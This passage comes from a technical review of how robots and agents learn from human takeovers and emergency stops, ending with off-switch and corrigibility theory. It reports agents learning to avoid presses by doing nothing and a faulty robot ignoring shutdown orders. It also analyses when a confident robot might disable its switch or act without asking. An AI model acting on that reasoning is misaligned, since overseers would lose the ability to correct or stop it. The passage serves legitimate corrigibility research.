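Q-OIL does the reverse of RLIF and gives a bonus for steps when the person is in control, to encourage the robot to explore what people do in those situations. Ordinary discounting would turn this into a reward for getting into trouble. If the supervisor took over the cart at step 9 and earned it a bonus of 1, the wrong steer at step 4 would receive 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, in credit. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by using two value estimates. One includes the current step's bonus but uses the other, which excludes all bonuses, to estimate the value of everything later. Q-OIL outperformed RLIF and the other methods in their tests, but it also uses a task-completion reward, which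 RLIF was designed to do without.

### Earlier vehicles that learned from takeovers

Two earlier projects had trained vehicles to avoid takeovers, and both made it hard for a vehicle to avoid them without doing its job. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, taught a small electric car to follow a lane on 250 metres of private road. The car's reward was its forward speed, and each attempt ended when the safety driver took over. The car therefore lost any reward it would have received by driving on, and it received none for standing still.

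The car learned from raw camera images in 35 attempts and 37 minutes, and needed one takeover in the test. With compressed images, it learned in 11 attempts and 15 minutes and needed none. Only driving straight ahead led to 11 takeovers. The driver could discard any attempt that had ended for an unrelated reason, such as another driver wanting to use the road.

Kendall and colleagues warned that a car with this reward might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in the UK. They also expected learning to slow as the car improved, because takeovers would become rarer.

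In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) trained a wheeled robot to drive along pavements. A person disengaged its autonomy when it hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, and then put it back on the pavement. A neural network learned from 17.4 kilometres of driving, with 1,926 disengagements, to predict how likely a sequence of steering commands was to end in a disengagement. The robot compared thousands of sequences at a time, took the first action of the safest one and then planned again. It controlled only its heading, so it couldn't avoid disengagements by staying still.

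With LaND, the robot averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements on 2.3 kilometres of new pavement, compared with 13.4 for a robot that imitated good driving. A method modelled on Kendall and colleagues' work, with a reward of −1 per disengagement, averaged 2.0 metres. Kahn and colleagues had to rebuild that system without the source code and trained it on a fixed set of recordings, so this isn't a fair test of the original. The result still shows how much can depend on how an agent learns from the same disengagements. After further training on another 1.3 kilometres of pavement, LaND's average on that stretch rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres.

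Kahn and colleagues say their method doesn't need to know the task, because the disengagements specify it implicitly. That is nearly true for a robot that must keep moving along a pavement, but many other robots can avoid a press by doing nothing useful.

### Robust Intervention Learning

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) use a simulated moon lander to demonstrate the problem. A supervisor stops the lander only if it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by never approaching the ground, and when trained with RLIF, it learned to stay in the air.

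Their geometric argument describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The expected number of presses is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The possible combinations of frequencies form a many-sided solid, and a weighted sum reaches its minimum at a corner of the solid, along an edge or across a whole face. If the supervisor objects to every departure from the best policy, the minimum is a single corner and avoiding presses solves the task. But when the supervisor objects to only one action in one state, the minimum is a large face, and the presses don't distinguish between the policies on it. RLIF's learning algorithm breaks such ties in favour of varied, random behaviour, regardless of the task.

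If a program can recognise success, a designer can break the tie by rewarding it. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a penalty of −1 before each takeover with a reward of 10 for completing the task. With γ at 0.99, success 100 steps away is worth about 3.7, so a robot has good reason to risk a press to reach it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' method reached 94% success on a box-arranging task, well ahead of RLIF, although they attribute this mainly to how it handles inconsistent presses.

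Pronovost and colleagues assume that no such reward is available. They call the problem Robust Intervention Learning, meaning that the agent should improve whether or not the presses pin down the task. Their solution, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning or RIFT, uses the policy the agent had before the presses began, which often comes from imitating demonstrations. At each step, the agent's objective is

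−φ(s, a) − ω · KL(π(s) ‖ π₀(s))

where φ(s, a) is the chance of a press and π₀ is the prior policy. KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and ω is a small weight, set to 0.001 for the lander. The agent tries to avoid presses, and among the ways of doing so it favours those closest to what it already did.

Suppose the cart's prior policy at step 4 gives a 60% chance to the wrong steer, 30% to going straight and 10% to stopping dead. Under RIFT's objective, the new probability of each action is proportional to

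π₀(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / ω)

With ω = 0.1, Q = −0.656 for the steer, and Q = 0 for the other two actions, the cart almost never steers. It goes straight about 75% of the time and stops about 25%. If the prior policy had given all three actions equal probability, the cart would drive straight and stop equally often.

Pronovost and colleagues prove that an exact solution to RIFT's objective never draws more presses than the prior policy, and draws fewer unless the prior policy already drew the minimum. The proof does not show that the solution will succeed at the task.

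RIFT also depends on how the program records a stop. If the program treats a stop as the end of the task, the agent loses all later reward, which can outweigh everything else. In one test with no penalty for presses, this loss alone taught the agent to avoid them and ruined its performance. RIFT therefore estimates what would have happened if the task had continued after the stop.

In tests with a simulated supervisor, RIFT succeeded far more often than RLIF, even when the presses were late or wrong:

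| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Presses on time | 62% | 99% |
| Presses 4 steps late | 46% | 99% |
| Presses 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the moments that call for a press | 20% | 95% |
| Presses wrongly in about 60% of runs | 56% | 95% |
| Presses wrongly in about 99% of runs | 59% | 61% |

Most of RLIF's figures have a margin of error of around 20 percentage points, but the gap is clear in every row except the last. Missed presses hurt RIFT little because they only reduce the average penalty. Wrong presses are worse because each one ends a run early, so the agent never observes what would have come next.

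RIFT can also learn behaviors that its prior policy lacks. When the supervisor objected even to descents that an expert would make, RIFT's landers learned to approach more slowly, and some circled back for a second attempt. The expert had not shown these behaviors either.

However, the prior policy has to contain useful information about the task. Pronovost and colleagues built one by training an agent only to avoid presses. It succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate. They also prove that when several policies avoid presses equally well, any fixed rule for choosing among them will give the wrong choice for some possible goal.

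No people took part in these experiments, and training ran for 2.5 million steps. A person would need nearly 70 hours to watch that many steps at ten actions a second, the rate of Luo and colleagues' robot arm.

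## The press as the start of a demonstration

A penalty discourages an action without showing the cart a better one. If the supervisor takes the wheel, the next few seconds show a competent driver dealing with the exact trouble the cart got into. Methods that treat the press as the start of a demonstration train the cart mainly to copy what the supervisor does in those seconds. Ordinary demonstrations are a poor substitute because good drivers seldom get into trouble, so they rarely show how to recover from it.

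### Compounding error and DAgger

The simplest way to learn from an expert is behavioural cloning, which records what the expert does in each state and trains a policy to predict it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why a cloned policy can fail badly even if it nearly always agrees with the expert. After a mistake, it may reach a state the expert never visited. It has no examples to follow there, so it is likely to make another mistake and end up somewhere even less familiar.

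Suppose the policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each step of the task costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the policy's total cost J(π) then satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, T²ε is 100, the cost of failing at every step. The extra cost is lower in most tasks, but Ross and Bagnell had earlier constructed one in which it does grow with the square of T.

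Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "Dataset Aggregation":

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a policy to copy them.
2. The policy performs the task, and the program records the states it reaches, including those it reached by mistake.
3. The expert says what they would have done in each of those states.
4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and returns to step 2.

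After enough rounds, the best of these policies has an extra cost of at most about uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in the states that the learner's own policies reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If u is 5, the extra cost in the 100-step example is at most about 5 plus the constant, instead of up to 100. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than behavioural cloning's.

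With DAgger, the supervisor would label every step of the cart's run with the right action. The supervisor would presumably choose driving straight on at step 4 and steering back at steps 5 to 8, so the cart would get the right action for the moment of the mistake.

### HG-DAgger and the missing steps

People find it hard to give DAgger those answers while a vehicle is moving. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out that a driver normally relies on feeling the car respond, but under DAgger the driver's steering has no effect while the learner is in control. Some versions switch control back and forth at random, which can feel like a delay in the steering. Drivers may then overcorrect, and the learner copies their overcorrections.

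In HG-DAgger (short for "human-gated" DAgger), the person decides when to take control and keeps it until the car is safe again. The program adds only the person's actions during these recoveries to its data. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road where a car had to weave between parked vehicles. Each method started with 10,000 recorded actions from a human driver and then collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds.

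In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger. In a short test on a real car with simulated obstacles, it had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, while behavioural cloning had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that the test was too small to be conclusive.

The drawback of this more natural arrangement is that the program learns nothing from the steps before the takeover. In the cart's run, the new data start at step 9, when the cart is already over the line, so they contain no example of driving straight on at step 4 or steering back at steps 5 to 8. The next time the cart reaches the same spot, it may well steer the wrong way again, cross the line and then recover neatly.

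Some of the lesson may carry over to earlier steps, since a cart that has learned to steer back from just over the line will probably steer similarly just before reaching it. That would limit the consequences of the wrong steer but not eliminate it.

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows with a small example that this problem can persist even if the imitation is perfect. An agent can go left into a bad state or right and avoid it. Whenever it enters the bad state, the expert takes over and demonstrates the way out. An agent that always goes left and then copies the way out has zero imitation error, even though the expert has to take over every time. An agent that goes right also has zero error, so HG-DAgger has no basis for preferring it.

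HG-DAgger uses the moment of takeover only to estimate where the finished policy will be unsafe. It trains several networks and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. It sets a danger threshold at the average uncertainty recorded during the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, cars that started above this threshold had about 12 times the collision rate of those that started below it. The threshold only helps assess the policy and does not change how the car drives.

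### Expert Intervention Learning: labels for the steps before a takeover

Spencer and colleagues' own method, Expert Intervention Learning or EIL, also learns from the driving before a takeover. It assumes that the person lets the robot carry on while its behaviour is good enough and steps in as soon as it is not. The program gives each possible action a cost Q(s, a), and the robot takes the action with the lowest cost. Training adjusts Q to reduce three kinds of error, where B is a fixed threshold between acceptable and bad actions:

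| Part of the run | Error |
|---|---|
| Robot's steps well before a takeover, or in a run without one | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| Robot's last steps before a takeover | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| Person's steps | Sum over all other actions a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) |

An error therefore occurs only if an acceptable action has a cost above the threshold or a bad action has a cost below it. In the person's steps, the error is zero if no other action has a lower cost than the one the person chose.

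In RLIF, Q would forecast future penalties, which would carry the effect of a press back to earlier steps. Here it does not, so the designer has to decide how many steps before a takeover count as bad. With a window of five steps, the cart would correctly label steps 4 to 8 as bad and steps 0 to 3 as acceptable. A window of four would label the wrong steer at step 4 as acceptable, which is worse than ignoring that step. Spencer and colleagues used 15 steps on their robot, about 3 metres of driving, because that was how far ahead the robot planned. The same window would label all nine of the cart's steps as bad.

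They tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to make a sharp right turn indoors. The table shows how much driving each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions, and how jerky its steering was after 24 rounds of training.

| Driver | Steps of human control | Total steps | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Over 1,680, without success | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
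| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Person | – | – | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with less driving, but it weaved. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to its data, which was mostly sharp recoveries. EIL also learned from the smooth stretches when nobody had stepped in, and it steered almost as smoothly as the person.

EIL can learn even without the person's driving. Spencer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the errors for acceptable and bad steps are enough to learn to stay in acceptable states as well as the available policies allow. An emergency stop alone would provide that information. But the method depends on the person applying a consistent standard. In another test, a simulated supervisor gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, and both EIL and HG-DAgger stopped improving early.

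### MILE: a model of the decision to step in

EIL treats silence as approval, although a supervisor may also stay silent because they don't see a mistake coming. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) allows for this by modelling how people decide whether to step in, which depends on what they think the robot will do and how bad the result would be. In the paper's example, a robot arm is moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. Someone is more likely to step in if they expect the arm to hit the jar, and if the jar is glass rather than plastic.

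The model compares the action a the person would take with the action a′ they expect from the robot:

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

Q is the value of an action to the person, E is an average over what they expect the robot to do, and c is the effort of stepping in. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at 0, about 0.84 at 1 and about 0.16 at −1.

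The program doesn't know Q. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people are more likely to choose actions with higher values, in such a way that the difference between two values equals the difference between the logarithms of the actions' probabilities. The policy's own probabilities can then stand in for Q. A second network estimates what the person expects the robot to do. Training minimises

½ × (error in predicting when the person steps in) + ½ × (error in predicting what they do)

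Suppose c is 1, and the cart's policy gives a probability of 0.74 to going straight and 0.10 to the wrong steer, so the logarithms differ by 2. A supervisor who would go straight and expects the steer should then step in with a probability of Φ(2 − 1), or 84%. If the supervisor does nothing, the prediction was poor, and training can correct it in two ways. It can make the steer more probable, since the supervisor seems not to mind it, or it can treat the steer as one the supervisor hadn't expected. The second explanation fits the cart's run better, but EIL can't represent it.

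MILE did best or tied for best on all four simulated tasks, compared with five other methods, including HG-DAgger and RLIF. However, the simulated supervisors decided when to step in according to MILE's own model, which gave it an advantage. In a more convincing test with a human supervisor, a robot arm had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole with very little clearance. Its initial policy couldn't do the task, despite 120 demonstrations. With MILE, it reached 80% success after four rounds of three supervised runs each, while the other imitation methods barely improved.

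Korkmaz and Bıyık also had ten people supervise the arm, and MILE predicted their takeovers better than an ordinary neural network did. The participants had first watched three runs of the robot's initial policy, so they had some idea of what to expect. People with a mistaken idea of the robot might be harder to predict. The model also uses only the current situation, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people step in after progress has stalled, which suggests that this omission is serious.

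### Predictive Preference Learning: a takeover before the mistake

All these methods have to use a takeover to judge driving that has already happened. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) instead show the person where the agent is heading, so that they can step in sooner. Once a second, the screen displays the path the agent would follow if it repeated its proposed action for the next ten steps. If the path ends in a crash, the person takes over for those ten steps.

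Each takeover then produces several training examples. The program assumes that the person would prefer their own action to the agent's both in the current state and in the next L states on the predicted path. For each of these states, the policy's loss is

−log σ(β log π(a⁺ | s) − β log π(a⁻ | s))

a⁺ is the person's action, a⁻ is the agent's, and π is the probability the policy gives each one. The constant β is set to 0.1, and σ turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the person's action becomes more probable relative to the agent's. A second loss trains the policy to copy the person's actions.

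If the cart had such a display, the supervisor could see at step 4 that the proposed steer would take the cart over the line, and drive straight on instead. The cart would learn to prefer going straight over steering toward the line, both at that spot and at the next few points on the predicted path. This preference becomes less reliable further along the path. Just short of the line, going straight may be better than steering further out, but a good driver would steer back.

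Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the agent can fall short of the person, and the bound includes both sides of this trade-off. A longer horizon L brings the examples closer to the states the agent will really reach, but makes the person's action less likely to still suit those states. In a driving simulator, performance was best at L = 4 and declined at larger values.

With a real person supervising, the agent reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps, 2,900 of them under human control. The session took 12 minutes. Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), an earlier method that trains its value estimates to favour the person's actions, reached 46% and needed 4,900 steps of human control. EIL reached 1%, so its good results in the indoor turn did not carry over to heavy traffic.

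A further test, with a trained driving program as the supervisor, showed that the contrast between the two actions matters. The full method succeeded in 81% of runs, compared with only 36% when the agent copied the preferred actions in the predicted states and ignored the rejected ones.

The method must predict the path, but the prediction need not be perfect. A simple formula for the car's motion, with all other traffic standing still, worked almost as well as the full simulator. Cai and colleagues assume that the person always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately, and they tested the method only in simulation.

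### Corrections in π∗0.6

In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence combined corrections with reinforcement learning in a much larger model, π∗0.6. It is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. It learns a task from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and attempts in which an expert took over by remote control (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*).

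People label each attempt as a success or a failure. A separate network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. The program uses these predictions to estimate each action's advantage over the usual behaviour. It then attaches the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the action and trains the model on all the actions, good and bad. When the robot works on its own, the program prompts the model for positive actions.

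The program marks every human correction as positive, whatever the network predicts. The robot's steps before a takeover can stay in the data with their own labels, so a wrong move can count as negative. HG-DAgger would discard that move. The cart's wrong steer would get a negative label if the network detected that the cart's prospects had dropped at step 4, and nobody would have to choose a window.

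Training on the robot's attempts and the corrections more than doubled its successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Amin and colleagues don't report how much of the improvement came from the corrections, and other results suggest that training on the robot's own attempts can help a lot without them. Without corrections, successes per hour rose by 50% on the simpler task of folding T-shirts and shorts, and in another test the robot learned to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, succeeding in 97% of attempts.

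Amin and colleagues warn that experts don't always correct well, though marking every correction as positive would be reasonable if they did. A takeover disrupts the robot's work, and even experts can't keep the quality consistent or improve fine points such as speed. The researchers therefore use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it hasn't found by itself.

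### How good are people's corrections?

Teegavarapu and colleagues also tested the assumption that corrections are good, in a study of eight people supervising simulated robots. All eight knew how to control robots remotely. The researchers used the value function they had trained for each of the three tasks to compare each correction with what the robot would have done. The person's action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, depending on the participant.

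The corrections were also worse than ordinary demonstrations by the same kind of people, judged by how many steps the task would still take after each action. That number averaged 1.91 times the best possible after a demonstrated action and 3.16 times after a correction. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot was further from success at the end than at the beginning. Someone who takes over in a hurry, with the robot arm in an awkward position, is unlikely to do as well as someone who starts from a position they chose.

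These figures may somewhat underrate the participants, because the researchers trained each value function along with a program that had its own way of doing the task. A person might grasp an object from the left where the program tended to grasp it from the right. But even good corrections can harm an agent that copies them strictly if they use a different method from its own, because it may learn a mixture of two incompatible methods.

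Q-OIL, the method Teegavarapu and colleagues developed in response, treats a correction as something worth trying. Its bonus for human-controlled steps only prompts the robot to try similar actions, and the reward for completing the task determines whether it keeps them. The policy minimises

−Q_opt(s, a) − λ log π(a_h | s_h)

The first term favours actions with a high estimated value, which includes the bonus. The second favours copying the action a_h that the person took in state s_h, but λ is only 0.1, so a better action can outweigh it. The bonus was 0.025 per step in most of the experiments. As the robot improves and people step in less often, steps with a bonus make up a smaller share of the data and have less influence.

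Without the bonus, Q-OIL is an existing combination of imitation and reinforcement learning, so comparing Q-OIL with and without it shows what the bonus contributes. Q-OIL did better with the bonus in two tasks, though the samples were small. In one, a two-armed robot had to pick up a bottle and put it into the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in half of its tests with the bonus and in none without it, and its supervisor had to take over 17 times during training with the bonus and 36 times without it. In the other, which involved pouring coffee beans from a test tube, seven out of ten tests succeeded with the bonus and three out of ten without it.

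Teegavarapu and colleagues also varied the skill of a simulated supervisor. When the corrections were perfect, HG-DAgger and other imitation methods were competitive with Q-OIL. As the supervisor got worse, all the methods performed worse, but the imitation methods fell further behind Q-OIL.

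## The press as evidence of what the person wants

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats the press as a choice between stopping the robot and letting it carry on, made by someone whose goals the robot doesn't know. The robot works out which goals would make that choice sensible. A cart that inferred its supervisor was worried about pedestrians could also slow down at other crossings, unlike one that only copies how its supervisor recovers from mistakes.

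### A choice between "off" and doing nothing

To interpret a press this way, the robot needs to know which options the person had, even if nobody listed them. It also needs a rule that turns each option into robot behaviour, because a goal can rate a path through the world but not a button press. If the person does nothing, the robot follows its intended path, ξ_R. If the person presses, the result is ξ_off, which is the same path up to the press, followed by standing still for the rest of the time. A candidate goal r gives each path a total reward, and the probability of a press at that moment is

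P(off | r) = exp(β·r(ξ_off)) / (exp(β·r(ξ_off)) + exp(β·r(ξ_R)))

The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they press half the time whichever option is better, and at a very high β they almost never choose wrongly. The robot multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the likelihood of the person's choice under that goal, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

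Suppose the cart starts with three equally likely goals, and the supervisor presses just as it is about to cross the line near a pedestrian. Later it crosses with nobody around, and the supervisor does nothing. Let standing still be worth 0, a crossing the supervisor minds −2 and a harmless one +2, with β at 1:

| Candidate goal | At the start | After the press | After the later silence |
|---|---|---|---|
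| Never cross the line | 33% | 47% | 11% |
| Don't cross near pedestrians | 33% | 47% | 79% |
| Crossing is fine | 33% | 6% | 11% |

The press nearly rules out the third goal but can't distinguish between the other two, even with a more reliable supervisor. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves more generally that if an action is the best choice under two goals, observing it can't make an agent certain which goal is true. Only observations from a different situation can distinguish them. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which includes emergency stops among its types of feedback, accordingly picks examples from several environments.

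The formula can give the wrong result when a press comes late. Both options include the path before the press, so if rewards add up over time, the reward for that path cancels out and the press is evidence only about what would have come next. In the cart's original run, the supervisor pressed after the cart had crossed the line, when standing still would have left it on the wrong side. If the cart was about to steer back, the formula would count the press as evidence against steering back.

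### The timing of a stop

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, treat the moment of the press as the thing the person chooses. They assume that the person sees the robot's whole planned path and picks the step t at which it should end:

P(t | r) = exp(β·r(ξ₀:ₜ)) / Σₖ exp(β·r(ξ₀:ₖ))

Here ξ₀:ₜ is the path up to step t, and the sum covers every step at which the person could have ended the path. This formula suits someone checking a plan on a screen. A supervisor who knew the cart's path and minded crossings would have stopped the cart before step 8, so a press after step 8 would wrongly suggest that they minded something later on the path.

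Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, look backwards instead. For each candidate goal, they calculate how far each action fell short of the best one available, and they assume that a person becomes more likely to press as these shortfalls build up. If nobody has pressed yet, the chance of a press at step τ is

h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ · Σₜ ρ^(τ−t) · shortfallₜ)

where the sum runs over the steps up to τ. A higher λ means a less forgiving person, and a ρ below 1 makes older mistakes count for less. Suppose the cart's wrong steer has a shortfall of 1 and nothing else has any, with λ at 0.5 and ρ at 0.8. The chance of a press is then 39% at step 4 and still 19% at step 8. The supervisor would stay silent from step 4 to step 7 about 23% of the time despite minding the steer, so the cart has no reason to take that silence as approval.

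This fits live supervision better, but it leaves out reaction time. It assumes that after a single mistake, a press is most likely on the same step as the mistake, which is rarely true of people. Baur and colleagues combine stops with demonstrations, ratings and comparisons by multiplying their likelihoods. In their benchmark tests with simulated feedback, this recovered the hidden reward better than any single type of feedback did.

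All of these formulas need an estimate of β, the person's reliability, and Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating it does far more harm than underestimating it. Suppose carrying on is worth 2 more than stopping under the true goal, and the supervisor presses the button by accident. The likelihood of that press under the true goal is 12% at β = 1 but about 0.005% at β = 5, so at the higher value a single accident almost rules out the true goal. Ghosal and colleagues also found that 20 responses from a simulated person pursuing a known goal were enough to estimate β, and the robot then learned about as well as it did with the true value.

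The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. For example, it may assume that a supervisor chose to stay silent when they were looking at their phone. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) sorts such errors into classes and finds that some make no difference on average, while others change what the robot infers and how well it performs. Extra options also change the meaning of a press. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it indicates that stopping was the more suitable response.

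### The off-switch game

The same reasoning can give an agent a motive to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action worth U to a person. The robot aims to do what is best for the person. The person knows U, but the robot knows only how probable each possible value is. The robot can act immediately, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

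A rational person allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Both facts survive averaging over the robot's beliefs, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without the person. Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

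Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off yields 0.
- Waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is worthwhile because the person presses the button in exactly the cases where the action would do harm. If presses came at random, waiting would yield some fraction of −2, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

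Real people fall somewhere between these extremes. If the person makes the wrong decision at rate e, whichever way U has turned out, waiting yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This stays above 0 until e reaches about 0.43, so the robot should defer even to someone whose judgement is not much better than a coin toss. A more confident robot should tolerate far fewer errors. If it gives a 95% chance to +10, acting yields 8.5 and waiting yields 9.5 − 10.5e, so waiting is worse than acting once the person errs more than about 9.5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can be almost certain where it should go and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

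They also analyse a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, and its slope π′(U) measures how strongly that decision responds to U. A correction means that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted part is what corrections would cost if they were unrelated to U, and the σ² part is the benefit of their not being random.

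More doubt therefore makes the robot more willing to wait, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than its evidence justified was less useful to the person. The loss grew with the number of actions the robot had to choose from.

### When the robot has learned enough

The game lasts one round, and there is no penalty for asking. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines what happens without these assumptions. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the game, in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. Corrigibility means accepting correction and shutdown. Over several rounds, a robot that is off can neither act nor learn, so it loses something by being switched off. A penalty for asking can also matter. For the robot with 95% confidence, letting even a person who never errs decide is worth only 1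 more than acting at once, so the robot would stop asking if the penalty for an interruption were greater than 1.

The person must also be the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might do best to disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses a related objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Once a robot has learned everything it can about what people want, their decisions give it no new information, so it has no reason to defer. The numbers above show this trend, since at 99% confidence in +10 the robot should wait only for someone who errs less than 2% of the time.

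One reply is that a robot that has correctly learned what people want does no harm by acting on it. This reply applies only if the robot's model could represent what people want.

### Obedience and faulty models

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's goals from the orders and does what it estimates to be best. They prove that with a correct model, the inferring robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. It can gain this advantage only by disobeying, and as it learns, it comes to follow only the right orders.

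A robot with a faulty model can lose this advantage. In simulations, robots whose models included irrelevant features of the situation obeyed too much but still did better than robots that followed every order. Robots whose models lacked a relevant feature obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than fully obedient ones. For instance, if none of the cart's candidate goals involved pedestrians, it would interpret presses near pedestrians as random errors by the supervisor.

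Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey its first ten orders and check how often its model, when fitted to just one order, would have recommended that order. A good model should nearly always do so, so frequent mismatches suggest that the model is missing something and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test protected robots whose models lacked features, and it did not reduce long-run performance when the model was complete. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

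Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can make a robot ignore a shutdown order even when it treats the order as evidence of what the person wants. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the person and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has put the wrong sign in the robot's reward formula, so it calculates +54 instead of −50. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever it learns from the person, so it ignores an order to shut down. In 5% of all cases, the robot is faulty and the risky action is worth −50. These cases lower the average outcome by 2.5, which is more than the other 95% can make up.

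Making the robot less certain about the person's preferences would not help, because the error is in the part of the model that the robot takes as given. Milli and colleagues' test would not catch every such error either. Carey describes a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it predicts the person's orders perfectly while always doing the wrong thing.

If engineers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the average value in Carey's example rises to 0.9. The person orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it does anything else. But if the robot can take a route on which the button doesn't work, the faulty version takes it, and the loss returns. Giving the robot as much reward for shutting down as it expected from continuing works if the detour lowers its reward, but fails if the detour raises it even slightly.

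Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, attached to an agent with no incentive to remove it, and thinks this is feasible within CIRL. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are sound. Carey doesn't dispute the theorem, but objects that people need an off switch most when that assumption has failed. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also points to a proposal by Thornley that doesn't rely on uncertainty, in which the agent has no preference between a longer run and a shorter one.

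### Private information

The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, someone asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

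| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and a person with version 2.0 should agree. The overall average is then (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The person can then infer from the request that the code is modern. So an agent may have good reason to act without asking a perfectly rational person whose goals it shares.

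Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make the decision with no loss of value. An assistant that could report everything it had observed could therefore always defer. But giving the person more information, or giving the assistant a limited way to send messages, can make the assistant defer less. In a version of the example with three operating systems, the person at first sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2, and the assistant always asks. When the person can see the full number, the average value rises from 1 to 1.33, but the best plan has the assistant ask about only one of the two types of code.

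### Deference learned over many steps

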